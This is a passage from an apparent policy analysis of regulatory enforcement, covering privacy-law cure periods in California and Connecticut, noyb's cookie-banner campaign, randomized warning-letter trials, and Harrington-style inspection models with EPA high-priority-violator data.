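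Bonta reached only one public settlement while the cure right lasted. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022 after failing to cure its violations within 30 days. Lowenstein Sandler's *CCPA Enforcement Actions* lists six more settlements between February 2024 and February 2026, ranging from $375,000 for the delivery company DoorDash to $2.75 million for Disney. The end of the cure right removed an obstacle to such cases, but settlements often come long after the conduct at issue, and California had also gained a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Kelley Drye's *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights* describes the agency's own cases against Ford and PlayOn.

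Charatan visited 25,000 popular websites every month from November 2022 to November 2023, a period that covers the months before and after the right to cure ended in January 2023. The software visited each site first with the privacy signal off and then with it on, and compared a short code that many sites use to record whether a visitor has opted out. The number of sites that changed the code in response to the signal rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023 and 814 in November 2023.

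We would expect this pattern if firms had relied on the cure right and complied as it expired, but other parts of the law changed on the same day. Sites no longer had to display an opt-out link if they respected the signal, which gave them a new reason to adopt it. The law also stopped covering many smaller businesses because one of its thresholds rose from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. The Sephora settlement, which concerned the same signal, was only a few months old. An update to a popular piece of privacy software could also have changed hundreds of sites at once. Charatan found no jump in July 2023, when enforcement of the new rules began. Because a site can record an opt-out and sell the data anyway, the code is imperfect evidence of compliance.

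Another survey began just as the cure right ended. Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, checked 1,016 websites twice a month from January to July 2023. Of the 496 that the law probably covered, 70 percent had displayed an opt-out link by the end of July. Of the 147 that had not, 43 said that they did not sell personal data, 37 offered another way to opt out that visitors could find only by reading the privacy policy, and 41 did not mention the law or the right to opt out. About 45 percent of the sites with a link broke the rules on its wording or appearance, mostly by using the old wording.

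The same team also visited the sites from Colorado, whose privacy law took effect in July 2023 with a temporary cure right. The number of sites showing Colorado visitors a link rose sharply around then, even though, by the waiting calculation, a firm that cared only about money would have left the link off until it received a notice. Most of these sites already had a link for Californians, so showing it in another state probably cost them little. The waiting problem is likely to be worse for duties that are expensive to meet.

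Ending the cure right has not brought general compliance in California. In April 2026 webXray, a firm headed by a former Google privacy engineer, published the results of a test of more than 7,000 popular websites. PYMNTS reports that major platforms' tracking tools kept running in most cases when the visitor sent the opt-out signal. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026) cites webXray's estimate that fines for all the failing sites could total billions of dollars.

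The formula offers one explanation. In the worked example, a firm without a cure right complies only if its yearly chance of detection is at least 4 percent, because 4 percent of $5 million is $200,000. At 1 percent, it violates whether or not it has a cure right. The attorney general reached seven settlements in more than five years, which suggests that most Californian websites face a very low risk. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which checked 11,708 sites, also stresses the need for effective enforcement, especially against large web publishers.

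An international comparison is consistent with this. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded the same popular websites from ten countries and found 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers from EU countries than from elsewhere. They rated enforcement as high only in the two EU countries, Germany and Spain. But EU law also requires consent before tracking starts, whereas California allows tracking until the user objects, so the rules may explain more of the gap than the fines do.

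### Connecticut and the TicketNetwork case

By April 2025, Connecticut's attorney general had sent over two dozen cure notices about privacy policies, in three rounds. Nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply. The office still kept finding obvious faults in other companies' policies, including some that had not been updated for years. Those companies may have been waiting for a notice, or they may not have known about the law. A regulator cannot tell which from the policies alone, and the two problems need different remedies.

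The high response also reflects the kind of violation that the office chose. A company can correct a privacy policy with little work, and the office can check the result online. Some cures required more work. A telehealth company that received a notice about its use of health data introduced a new consent process and formally assessed the risks. The office has rarely used notices to enforce the duties to protect children online, which began in October 2024. The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* records two in the first year. The office relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and hard for companies to fix.

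TicketNetwork, a ticket seller, was the first company to pay a penalty under the act. The office sent it a cure notice on 9 November 2023, four months after the act took effect. The company's privacy policy was largely unreadable and omitted important rights, and some of the tools for making requests did not work. TicketNetwork had until 8 January 2024 to fix these problems without a penalty.

The company did not do so. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025), TicketNetwork repeatedly assured the office that it had fixed the problems when it had not, and it failed to answer follow-up letters on time. It corrected the policy in December 2024, about eleven months after the deadline. Under a settlement announced in July 2025, the company paid $85,000 and agreed to review its privacy policy at least once a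 year, keep figures on customers' requests about their data, and report those figures to the attorney general.

The attorney general stressed that no company other than TicketNetwork had repeatedly given false assurances. Many companies had needed follow-up after their first response, but so far as the office has reported, none of the others paid a penalty over its privacy policy. The 60-day limit therefore seems to have been flexible for companies that cooperated. The case also supports the Texas rule that a company must document its cure, since an office that relies on a company's word may take months to discover that nothing has changed. It is unclear whether the $85,000 TicketNetwork paid was more than it saved by delaying.

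Connecticut's cure right expired on 1 January 2025, but the attorney general's office continued to send notices of violation. In August 2025 it joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that appeared to ignore the opt-out signal, asking them to comply immediately.

### The noyb cookie-banner campaign

The most detailed figures on partial compliance come from noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna. It can file complaints with Europe's data protection authorities, which can impose fines, but it cannot impose fines itself. In 2021 it began a campaign against cookie banners (the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking) that were designed in ways that made refusal difficult. It sent each company a draft complaint and instructions for fixing the banner, and promised not to file the complaint if the company complied fully in time.

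The first round covered 516 websites, whose owners had 30 days to fix their violations. noyb (2021) reports that they fixed 42 percent of the violations, but 82 percent of the companies still had at least one because many had fixed only some. The group filed 422 complaints. If noyb had counted every company that made any improvement as a success, as California appears to have done, its success rate would have been much higher than 18 percent.

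Of the companies with pre-ticked boxes, 68 percent removed them, but only 18 percent of those that needed an easy way to withdraw consent added one. The group's chairman, Max Schrems, said that larger companies and sites that depended heavily on advertising largely ignored the offer. That fits Becker's account, since these sites probably had the most revenue to lose. Some companies told noyb that they feared losing out to competitors that did not comply, and others wanted a clear ruling from the authorities first.

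In the last round, companies had 60 days but fixed only 24 percent of the violations, and 80 percent of the companies fell short of full compliance. The two rounds reached different companies, so the results don't show that a shorter period works better. So many sites improved after the first round that noyb had to scan them all again to find the remaining violations (*More Cookie Banners to go*, 2022). The later notices therefore went to companies that were less willing to change, which Schrems calls "hopeless cases" in noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners*.

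Companies probably also had less reason to fear a new complaint by the last round, because the authorities had not decided any of those that noyb filed in August 2021. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar companies 30 or 60 days during the same months.

The group also looked at companies it had never contacted. In March 2021 it had found violations on 3,672 websites that used banner software from OneTrust. It scanned them again in October 2022 and could compare 1,631, of which 1,148 had not received a draft complaint. According to noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022), 543 of these 1,148 sites (47 percent) had improved their banners, but only 78 (7 percent) fully complied.

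The group attributes the improvement to general deterrence, and some companies said they had changed their banners after hearing about the campaign. But OneTrust had also alerted its customers and changed its software's default settings, and the French data protection authority had issued guidelines and required Google to add a "reject" button. OneTrust's changes were partly a response to the campaign, so the campaign deserves some credit for them, but they could have improved many banners even if no website owner feared a complaint. The figures also exclude more than half of the original sites, including those that had closed or switched to other software.

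These spillovers also make it hard to measure what the draft complaints achieved. In the same comparison, companies that received a draft complaint fixed nearly half of their violations. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 47 percent of other sites that improved, because it counts violations rather than websites. The comparison is also limited because the group chose the most visited sites for its complaints. Still, the campaign shows that companies may respond to the prospect of enforcement even before a regulator has fined anyone.

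### The case for cure periods

IAPP's *Gaps in website opt-out functionality under the microscope in privacy enforcement* explains that a website may keep sharing data through hidden trackers after a visitor has opted out, often without the company's knowledge. A notice can end such a violation within weeks, whereas a lawsuit may take years and leave the tracker running. Abernethy suggested that a law with a reasonable cure period may in some cases help consumers more than immediate penalties would.

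Critics can reply that a guaranteed cure period protects even firms that break the rules deliberately. It also weakens the incentive to look for mistakes, since a firm can save the cost of checking its website by waiting for the regulator to do it. Under a discretionary cure, the regulator can excuse honest mistakes and fine deliberate violations, but it has to tell them apart, often with little evidence, and firms have to trust its judgement. Some regulators avoid part of this problem by giving extra time only to firms that report their own violations.

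Unclear rules provide a second justification, particularly when a law is new. Charlotte Lunday, another lawyer in Duball's article, said California's notices helped clarify how the attorney general interpreted ambiguous parts of the law. It seems unfair to fine a firm for a reasonable reading of a rule that nobody had yet explained. But this argument weakens as the regulator publishes its interpretations, so it supports a cure right that expires. It also doesn't cover the many violations that involve no ambiguity, such as a privacy policy that leaves out customers' rights altogether.

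Small firms may need more time because they have no lawyers or privacy staff, but state privacy laws already exempt many of them. California's law covers only businesses that have annual revenue above $25 million, handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A legislature that wanted to protect small firms could limit the cure right to them.

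Cure notices also save the regulator money. Connecticut had six full-time privacy lawyers in early 2024, and they obtained dozens of corrections without going to court. The TicketNetwork case, by contrast, took 20 months from notice to settlement. But a regulator can send notices without guaranteeing firms time to correct the violation, as Connecticut has done since its cure right expired. The regulator can still close the case when a firm corrects an honest mistake, and a firm that has deliberately delayed complying can no longer count on avoiding a fine.

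## Warning letters and compliance notices

A warning letter imposes no penalty, so it can change a firm's behaviour only through what the firm learns from it. A regulator can use it to inform the firm of a rule, show that it has detected a breach, threaten a next step, or explain how to fix the problem. In a large German trial, 57 percent of website owners who received a letter or email about a privacy fault fixed it, compared with 9 percent of those who received nothing. But the fault was easy to fix, and most owners had not known about it. Letters have had much less effect where the fix was harder, or where the regulator only announced more inspections.

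A warning letter can put considerable pressure on a company without a fine, as one from the Government of British Columbia (2025) to Secure Energy Services shows. The company had 30 days to report what it had corrected and how it would prevent similar breaches. The ministry gave it priority for a follow-up inspection and warned that enforcement could escalate if the company did not restore compliance. The ministry also added the letter to the company's compliance history, which it will consider if there is another violation.

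Regulators also use letters to reach people who can get a breach corrected. According to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Reports on Compliance and Enforcement*, the agency may write to senior company officials or third parties when a firm has not corrected a breach. It also writes to firms that have corrected one, to tell them what could happen if they repeat it.

### A trial with 4,754 websites

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) tested which features of a notice matter. The researchers looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, which records what visitors do, without a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving the setting off broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million sites and found the fault on 12.7 percent of them.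 Their trial covered 4,754 of these sites, run by 4,594 owners, and excluded public bodies, which do not face GDPR fines.

The researchers randomly assigned the site owners to a control group, which received nothing, or to one of 18 versions of the notice. The versions combined two media (letter or email), three senders (a private citizen, a computer science group at one university or a law group at another) and three arguments. The notice described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could bring a fine of up to 4 percent of turnover. None of the senders had the power to fine anyone. Every notice linked to an online tool where owners could check their site. The researchers ran the tool without revealing their connection to it.

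Software checked each site four times a day. After a month the researchers sent a reminder to owners who had not fixed the fault. After two months, 56.6 percent of all notified owners had fixed it, compared with 9.2 percent of the control group. Among notified owners, the rate ranged from 33.9 percent for the computer scientists' email about privacy to 76.3 percent for the law group's letter about fines.

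The table shows the share of owners who had fixed the fault after about five weeks, just before the reminders went out. These figures give a more reliable comparison of the versions than later figures, because the researchers sent some owners the wrong reminder.

| Feature | Version | Fixed before the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| Medium | Email | 33.7% |
| Sender | Law research group | 45.0% |
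| Sender | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| Sender | Computer science group | 38.6% |
| Argument | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 49.9% |
| Argument | Breach of the law | 43.4% |
| Argument | Harm to privacy | 30.4% |
| No notice | Control group | 7% |

Comparing the three messages helps separate some of a letter's effects. Telling owners about the fault and how to fix it, without mentioning the law, raised the rate by about 23 percentage points over the control group. Citing the law added 13 points, and mentioning fines added another 6.5. More than half of the effect therefore came without any explicit legal threat. But some owners may have inferred a threat, and every notice revealed that somebody had detected the fault, so the trial can't separate the effect of being detected from that of the instructions.

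The medium mattered more than the sender. Letters outperformed emails by about 11 points, though spam filters may explain part of this gap. Among the senders, only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. The researchers' suggested explanation is that recipients consider whether the sender could plausibly impose consequences. If so, a regulator might do better than any of these senders, but the trial did not include one.

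After the trial, the researchers surveyed the owners and analysed 477 responses. Only 12.7 percent of those who answered the question said they had known that the setting was off, and 19.5 percent said they had not known that their site used Google Analytics. Owners who distrusted the notices were probably less likely to respond, and some respondents may have claimed ignorance to look better. But 36 percent of the owners who complied removed Google Analytics altogether, which supports the survey answers because it suggests that these owners had little use for the data.

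These owners did not know that they had anything to correct, unlike a firm of the kind Becker describes, which would delay compliance until a warning arrived. A higher fine would not have helped unless somebody told them about the violation. The corrections also lasted. Seven months after the trial, only 3.5 percent of the sites that had complied were breaking the rule again.

The results depend heavily on the choice of fault. The researchers wanted one that software could detect from outside without false alarms, and that owners could easily fix and had no reason to leave in place. Among sites whose owners used the checking tool and later complied, a quarter did so within 3.3 minutes of the first check and half within about two hours. A missing label on a chatbot is a similar fault, but an inadequate assessment of an AI model's risks is not, because a proper one costs far more and nobody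 can check it by loading a web page.

### How firms read a warning

Graduated enforcement relies on firms noticing when the regulator becomes stricter. The mistake with the reminders in the German trial provides some evidence on this. The researchers meant to repeat each owner's original argument, but every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines. Some owners therefore received a mild letter followed by a threatening one, as they would from a regulator that starts with persuasion.

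The harsher reminder was less effective for these owners than for those threatened with fines both times. Among owners who had not complied before the reminder, 45 percent of those who had received the threat of fines both times did so afterward, compared with 32 percent of those whose first letter had cited only the law and 30 percent of those whose first letter had concerned privacy. We would expect the opposite if escalation worked well, since owners who had already ignored a threat of fines should have been the most stubborn.

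Maass and colleagues suggest that some recipients had begun to recognise the messages and no longer read them closely, so they may have missed the new threat. Because the error was unplanned, no comparison group received the correct reminders. A regulator may still want to change the sender or form of a more serious notice, as well as its wording.

Reminders seemed to help overall. Nearly 30 percent of the notified sites that were still at fault complied after the reminder, while hardly any sites in the control group did in the same weeks. Earlier trials found little or no effect from repeated notices, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

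Firms can also mistake a notice for a threat. The notices made no demands, but a quarter of the 252 owners who explained their distrust took them for threats, spam or advertisements. Owners rated the private citizen as the least trustworthy sender but responded to him about as often as to the computer scientists. They may have feared that his letter was the first step towards a lawsuit, since German law lets competitors demand money from firms that break such rules.

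Mascini and van Wijk (2009) reported in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* that businesses often experienced an inspector's approach as more coercive than the inspector had intended. This is a problem for the enforcement pyramid, in which persuasion is supposed to preserve the goodwill of firms that want to comply. If a firm takes the first friendly letter as an accusation, the regulator loses that goodwill without gaining the deterrent effect of a fine.

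Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition and consumer regulator and found only limited support for the predictions of responsive regulation theory. The evidence was the businesses' own accounts, and the regulator had not assigned its approach at random, so the weak result could reflect poor measurement or a flaw in the theory.

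### When the fix is harder

A later trial, *Is Personalization Worth It?* (Kriecherbauer, Schwank and colleagues, 2024), had much weaker results. It covered 119 German fitness and sports blogs that started Google Analytics before visitors consented. The researchers sent 40 bloggers an email from a fictitious reader that mentioned the blogger's name and latest article, sent 39 a generic email with the same request, and sent 40 nothing.

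After two months, 18 percent of the bloggers who received the personal email had fixed the problem, compared with 21 percent for the generic email and 10 percent for the control group. Personalizing the email apparently made little difference. With so few blogs, even the gap between the notified bloggers and the control group could easily be due to chance.

The emails made an ethical argument and did not mention the law, an approach that had also been the least effective in the larger trial. But the bloggers also had more to lose by complying, because they would have had to rebuild their consent banners or give up data on some of their visitors. Several replied that they lacked the resources or needed Google Analytics.

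Replies were a poor guide to compliance. Of the six bloggers who said they had removed the tracker or would do so, two did not remove it. Five insisted that the tracker started only after consent, and none of them fixed the fault even after the researchers corrected them and sent a link to a checking tool. Bloggers who left the fault in place were also more likely to reply (38 percent) than those who fixed it (27 percent). Kriecherbauer and colleagues speculate that a polite answer may make people feel they have done their part. A regulator that measures the effect of its letters by counting replies will overestimate it, as TicketNetwork's false assurances in Connecticut also showed.

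Some recipients of a warning cannot fix the fault themselves. The German website trial initially included 22 sites on the free version of WordPress.com, where the company had installed the tracker and the owners could not change its settings. One owner contacted WordPress.com, and the company corrected the fault for all of them.

The same difficulty arises with mobile apps. *Share First, Ask Later (or Never?)* (Nguyen, Backes and colleagues, 2021) found 24,838 Android apps that sent personal data to other companies without users' explicit prior consent. The researchers notified the affected developers and used the replies to investigate the causes. Many developers build apps with code from advertising companies, and Facebook's code assumed that users had consented unless the developer changed the setting. The researchers therefore addressed their recommendations to everyone involved, including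 the suppliers of such code. One letter to a supplier could correct thousands of apps. Regulators may likewise have to choose between writing to a firm that uses an AI system and writing to the company that built it.

Practical help can make a difficult fix easier. Stafford found that federal compliance assistance raised compliance among American firms that produce hazardous waste. However, state assistance programmes appeared to make inspections less likely for the smallest producers, so advice may sometimes replace monitoring. The evidence on checking tools is less clear. Nearly half of the notified owners in the German trial used the tool they were offered, but Maass and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which adding a tool made no significant difference to the number of fixes.

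Another option is to attach an immediate consequence to inaction. Maass and colleagues describe a study of internet users with infected computers, in which cutting off their internet access until they removed the infection worked better than emailing them.

### Letters from environmental regulators

Regulators have seldom tested whether their warning letters work. The legal scholar Delcianna Winders called published data on the effectiveness of warnings "virtually non-existent", in an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* The workplace safety lotteries in California and the federal system tested inspections, not letters. Most evidence on environmental warnings comes from ordinary enforcement records.

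The Canadian province of Manitoba relied almost entirely on warnings to make petrol stations and other fuel storage sites keep proper inventory records, which can reveal a leaking tank. Between 1983 and 1998 it responded to 97 percent of violations with a warning, according to Eckert's 2001 thesis, *Essays on the implementation of environmental regulations in Canada*. Eckert estimated each site's chance of inspection from its characteristics and record, then examined whether sites with a higher chance violated less.

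Eckert (2004), in *Inspections, warnings, and compliance*, finds that inspections backed by warnings improved compliance by a small amount, even though few violators were prosecuted. The study can't isolate the effect of the warnings because nearly every violator received one, leaving hardly any unwarned violators for comparison. The regulator also chose which sites to inspect, so the estimate depends on how well her model accounts for that choice.

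Telle's Norwegian experiment avoided this problem by assigning letters and audits at random. The environmental agency had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported goods from Asia that could contain hazardous substances, such as toys and electronics. It had done little to enforce the rules on these products. In a letter of one to two pages, it told randomly chosen firms that it would audit more importers, reminded them of their duties, and warned that it could report serious violations to the police.

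When the agency began its audits a few months later, firms that had received the letter complied no better than those that had not. Telle considers whether this was because the agency relied on warnings, because firms did not believe the announcement, or because recipients passed the letter on to firms in the comparison group. The comparison used only a few hundred audits, so it could have missed a small effect.

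An audit had a much clearer effect. Inspectors or the firms themselves reported violations at 41 percent of firms that had not been audited the year before, compared with 26 percent of those that had. The reduction was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 points after a "self-audit", a form that the agency sent for the firm to complete and return. The self-audit was more like a letter than a visit, but it required the firm to examine its own products and answer specific questions, which may have taught it more than a general reminder of its duties.

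Telle's review of tax research reports similar findings. In Denmark, letters that told taxpayers they had a 50 or 100 percent chance of an audit improved reporting, but surprisingly little. In another trial, high-income taxpayers who received a letter announcing more audits reported much less tax than similar taxpayers who received no letter.

Unlike these letters, each German notice identified a particular fault on the recipient's own site. Evidence of detection may matter more than a general threat, but no trial has compared the two directly, and importers who have to check their products for chemicals face a harder task than website owners who have to change a setting.

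### When warnings sustain compliance

Nyborg and Telle's example of 1,000 firms also shows how much warnings can reduce the risk that accidental breaches tip an industry into widespread violation. Complying costs each firm $20,000, and each dollar the regulator spends on a case yields two dollars in penalties. Suppose the regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions. If ten firms violate, it can spend $10,000 on each case and impose a penalty of $20,000 per firm, which equals the cost of complying. If eleven violate, the penalty drops to about $18,200 per firm, and violating becomes cheaper than complying.

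Suppose every firm tries to comply, but each has a 0.8 percent chance of violating by accident in a given year. On average, eight firms will violate each year, and there is an 18 percent chance that more than ten will. Over 15 years, there is about a 95 percent chance of at least one year with more than ten violations. After such a year, firms expect low penalties the next year, so they all stop complying, and the regulator lacks the resources to bring them back into compliance.

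A warning gives a firm a second chance to comply before prosecution. In the model, a firm that fails once has the same 0.8 percent chance of failing again, so only about one firm in 15,600 fails twice. The chance that more than ten firms will need prosecution in one year is practically zero.

This assumes that a firm's second failure is unrelated to its first, which is optimistic for a badly managed firm. But warnings would help even if half of the warned firms failed again. Four firms a year would then face prosecution on average, and the chance of more than ten would be about 0.3 percent. It is more serious if many firms make the same mistake at once, as they might under a new and confusing law. The regulator then needs to explain the rule as well as warn the firms, because otherwise they could all fail again.

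Nyborg and Telle also assume that a firm does not benefit from waiting for a warning before it complies, because proving its compliance afterwards costs more than it gains from the delay. This is plausible if the regulator inspects every firm every year, because waiting then postpones the expense of complying by only a few months. It is much less plausible if inspections are rare and a firm can expect to wait years for a notice.

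Warnings stop working once violations are widespread. A warned firm ignores the letter because it can see that the regulator has too many cases to impose a serious penalty on any of them. Bad publicity can weaken in the same way. The press may report at length on a polluter if it is the only one facing prosecution, but will pay little attention if it is one of hundreds. A regulator can preserve the stigma of prosecution by keeping most accidental violators out of court.

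Norwegian enforcement records fit the view that warnings need a credible threat behind them. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that the pollution authority inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators. Minor violations were common and enforcement against them was lax, but serious violations, which faced a credible threat of punishment, seemed relatively rare. Serious violations may also be rarer for other reasons, such as damage to a firm's reputation, so the pattern alone can't prove that the threat was responsible.

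### Warnings that raise the next penalty

Connecticut's letters about late reports of data breaches show how a warning can make the next violation more expensive. The state Attorney General's office received more than 1,830 breach reports in 2025 and sent 63 warning letters about delays. It uses these letters to explain that the 60-day deadline runs from the day a company notices suspicious activity, not from the day it works out whose data was affected.

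A company that waited until its investigation ended to report may have honestly misread the rule, and the letter corrects that mistake. Once a company has received the letter, it can no longer plausibly claim to have misread the rule, whether or not its first delay was a mistake. This supports the Connecticut Attorney General's threat to treat another late report as wilful.

The office does not have to start with a letter, and it has demanded payments for some of the longest delays. Nextiva, a telephone service provider, paid $15,000 after it took until September 2023 to tell people about a January 2020 breach. Omni Healthcare paid $105,000 in November 2025 because it reported a ransomware attack more than fourteen months after it happened. The office's accounts of these cases mention no earlier warning letters, so it is unclear whether any company has paid more because it ignored one.

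The threat also doesn't matter to companies that never suffer another breach. But unlike Texas's reusable cure right, it gives a company that has already been warned more to lose the second time.

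## Heavier inspection and penalties for repeat violators

Many regulators go further than Connecticut does with its warning letters by inspecting firms with bad records more often and fining them more heavily. In theory, this approach can make a firm comply even when the fine it risks is smaller than the cost of complying. The most detailed evidence comes from American air pollution rules. Economists estimate that if regulators had collected the same total in fines without charging the worst offenders more, pollution damage would have been 164 percent higher. But that estimate relies on a model of how plants behave, and the model does not test whether leniency towards first violations encourages plants to commit them.

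### Harrington's two-group model

To explain how plants could comply despite rare inspections and low fines, Harrington imagined a regulator that divides firms into two groups. It seldom inspects the light group and often inspects the heavy group, where fines are also higher. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the heavy group and can return once it passes an inspection there.

Suppose complying costs a firm 100 per period. The firm's chance of being inspected each period is 10 percent in the light group and 50 percent in the heavy group. A firm caught violating in the light group gets only a warning and moves to the heavy group, where the fine is 150. One clean inspection returns it to the light group. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so it treats a cost of 100 next period like a cost of 95 today.

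The expected fine in the heavy group is 75 per period (0.5 × 150), so by Becker's condition the firm should violate rather than pay 100 to comply. But complying also gives it a 50 percent chance of returning to the light group, where violating costs nothing until an inspector calls. Let L and H be the present value of the firm's future costs, starting in the light and heavy groups, if it violates in the light group and complies in the heavy one:

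L = 0.95 × (0.9L + 0.1H)

H = 100 + 0.95 × (0.5L + 0.5H)

The solution is L ≈ 306 and H ≈ 468, so the firm would pay about 161 to be in the light group. A 50 percent chance of being there next period is worth about 77 (0.5 × 0.95 × 161). Complying costs only 25 more than the expected fine, so the firm complies. It would comply even if doing so cost 320 per period, more than twice the fine itself.

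In the light group, the firm violates for ten periods on average before an inspector catches it. It then complies for two periods on average before it passes an inspection and returns to the light group. The firm therefore complies one-sixth of the time, without ever paying a fine. The regulator inspects it in one-sixth of all periods. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violator it caught 150, the expected fine would be 25 per period and no firm would comply.

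Spreading inspections evenly is a weak alternative, however. The regulator could permanently select a quarter of the firms and give each a two-thirds chance of inspection. Their expected fine would equal the cost of complying, so the same number of inspections would produce 25 percent compliance without using firms' records. Harrington's scheme can achieve higher compliance if the regulator cuts the inspection rate in the heavy group from 50 to 26 percent. Firms then take longer to earn their way out of that group, and complying while they wait is still just worthwhile. Compliance rises to 28 percent with fewer inspections than before.

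The example also shows the drawback of not fining violators in the light group. The firm would violate there even if complying cost only 1 per period, because the worst that can happen is a spell in the heavy group, where it has to comply, and that costs no more than complying all along. Raising the heavy group's fine to 15,000 would not help, because the firm never pays it. The regulator would need to fine violators in the light group or make the heavy group burdensome for compliant firms too. Extra audits and paperwork costing about 550 per period would be enough in this example.

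This result assumes that a firm can comply immediately and perfectly once it enters the heavy group. A firm that might fail by accident, or needs a year to install equipment, has more reason to stay out of that group. Firms' costs also differ, so if the regulator charges a small fine in the light group, firms with very low costs always comply, those with very high costs never do, and the rest alternate as in the example.

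Firms must also care about the future. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* makes this a general condition for cooperation between firms and regulators. In the example, the firm would violate in both groups if its discount factor were below about 0.42. A firm that expects to close or leave the industry soon might have a discount factor that low.

The scheme works because the prospect of returning to the light group gives firms an incentive to comply. Texas's reusable cure right creates no such incentive, because a firm never loses it. Colorado can deny the right to repeat violators, but its law does not say how a firm could regain it.

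Some theorists have proposed a third group for habitual offenders that firms could never leave. According to Cason and Gangadharan's *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006), this could greatly reduce violations if inspectors never made mistakes. But if inspectors sometimes fail a compliant firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period.

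### Laboratory tests

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students, who each chose 61 times whether to comply and earned more money if they chose well. Students in the light group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the heavy group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. Cason and Gangadharan varied the cost of complying and the chance that a student in the heavy group would return to the light group after a clean inspection.

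The clearest test of the scheme set the cost of complying at 200, above the heavy group's expected fine of 150. In theory, all students in that group should comply if a clean inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning them to the light group, and none should if the chance is 10 percent. In fact, 37 percent of decisions were violations when the chance was high and 49 percent when it was low. In the later rounds, when students had more experience, the gap widened, with rates of 29 and 47 percent. The prospect of returning increased compliance, but much less than the model predicts.

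The prediction about the light group was more accurate. Students in that group violated 73 to 93 percent of the time when violating was the profitable choice under the model. When complying cost 7, less than their expected fine of 10, they violated 17 percent of the time.

Cason and Gangadharan found that students made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more, and that risk aversion did not explain the results. This is a problem for finely tuned schemes like the one in the example that achieves 28 percent compliance. If complying is only slightly better than violating, many people will fail to notice. A regulator that wants reliable compliance has to widen the gap with more inspections or higher fines.

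Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared Harrington's scheme with random audits and with one Friesen had designed. Under Friesen's scheme, the regulator never inspects the light group and moves firms into the heavy group by lottery. This follows from the theory, because if the regulator expects every firm in the light group to violate, it learns nothing by checking. Half of all inspections in the worked example take place in the light group, so a lottery would halve the number of inspections without reducing compliance.

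In the laboratory, Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. A lottery would be hard to defend in an industry where most firms comply from the start, because many of them would face heavy inspection for no reason.

Regulators can also address the penalty-free first step by checking past conduct. In an earlier tax-audit experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, some people caught cheating faced audits of future years and others faced audits of past years. Compliance was lower under the threat of future audits, because people could cheat until their first audit and then report honestly until the extra scrutiny ended. But regulators can check past conduct only if records survive. They can audit an old tax return, but may have no way to measure a factory's emissions from two years ago.

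All these experiments involved small payments. The students had no lawyers or shareholders and no reputation at stake, so the effects may be larger or smaller for companies.

### High-priority violators

Some regulators behave roughly as Harrington suggested. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study by Eric Helland, who found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after discovering a violation.

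But mild enforcement and high compliance can have other explanations. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes that an agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. For example, the agency might overlook a minor breach at one plant if the owner cleans up another. To test for history-dependent enforcement, researchers therefore have to look at how plants respond when their status changes.

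The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created a formal group for heavier enforcement under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Its 1998 guidelines told state agencies, which do most of the enforcement, to concentrate on "high-priority violators". These plants face more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for correction. They leave this status only after resolving all outstanding violations, including minor ones that would not have qualified them for it.

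For example, in 2011 a worker or contractor at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene. The plant became a high-priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The plant returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

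Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using records of more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. The records contain 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant in one quarter. Plants were in compliance in about 96 percent of them. The table gives the averages for a single quarter.

| Plant's status | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
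|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

High-priority violators were fined about 13 times as much as regular violators, although their pollution caused only about twice as much damage. The extra fines seem to reflect more than the harm done. But the table cannot show whether the larger fines made plants comply, since plants enter the highest category by violating the rules seriously or often.

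### How the model infers plants' costs

The records show when plants invested in pollution control but not what the investments cost, so the economists inferred the cost from plants' choices. They first estimated how likely a plant with a given record, industry and location was to be inspected, fined or given a different status. They could then calculate how much a violating plant would expect to save in future fines by investing now.

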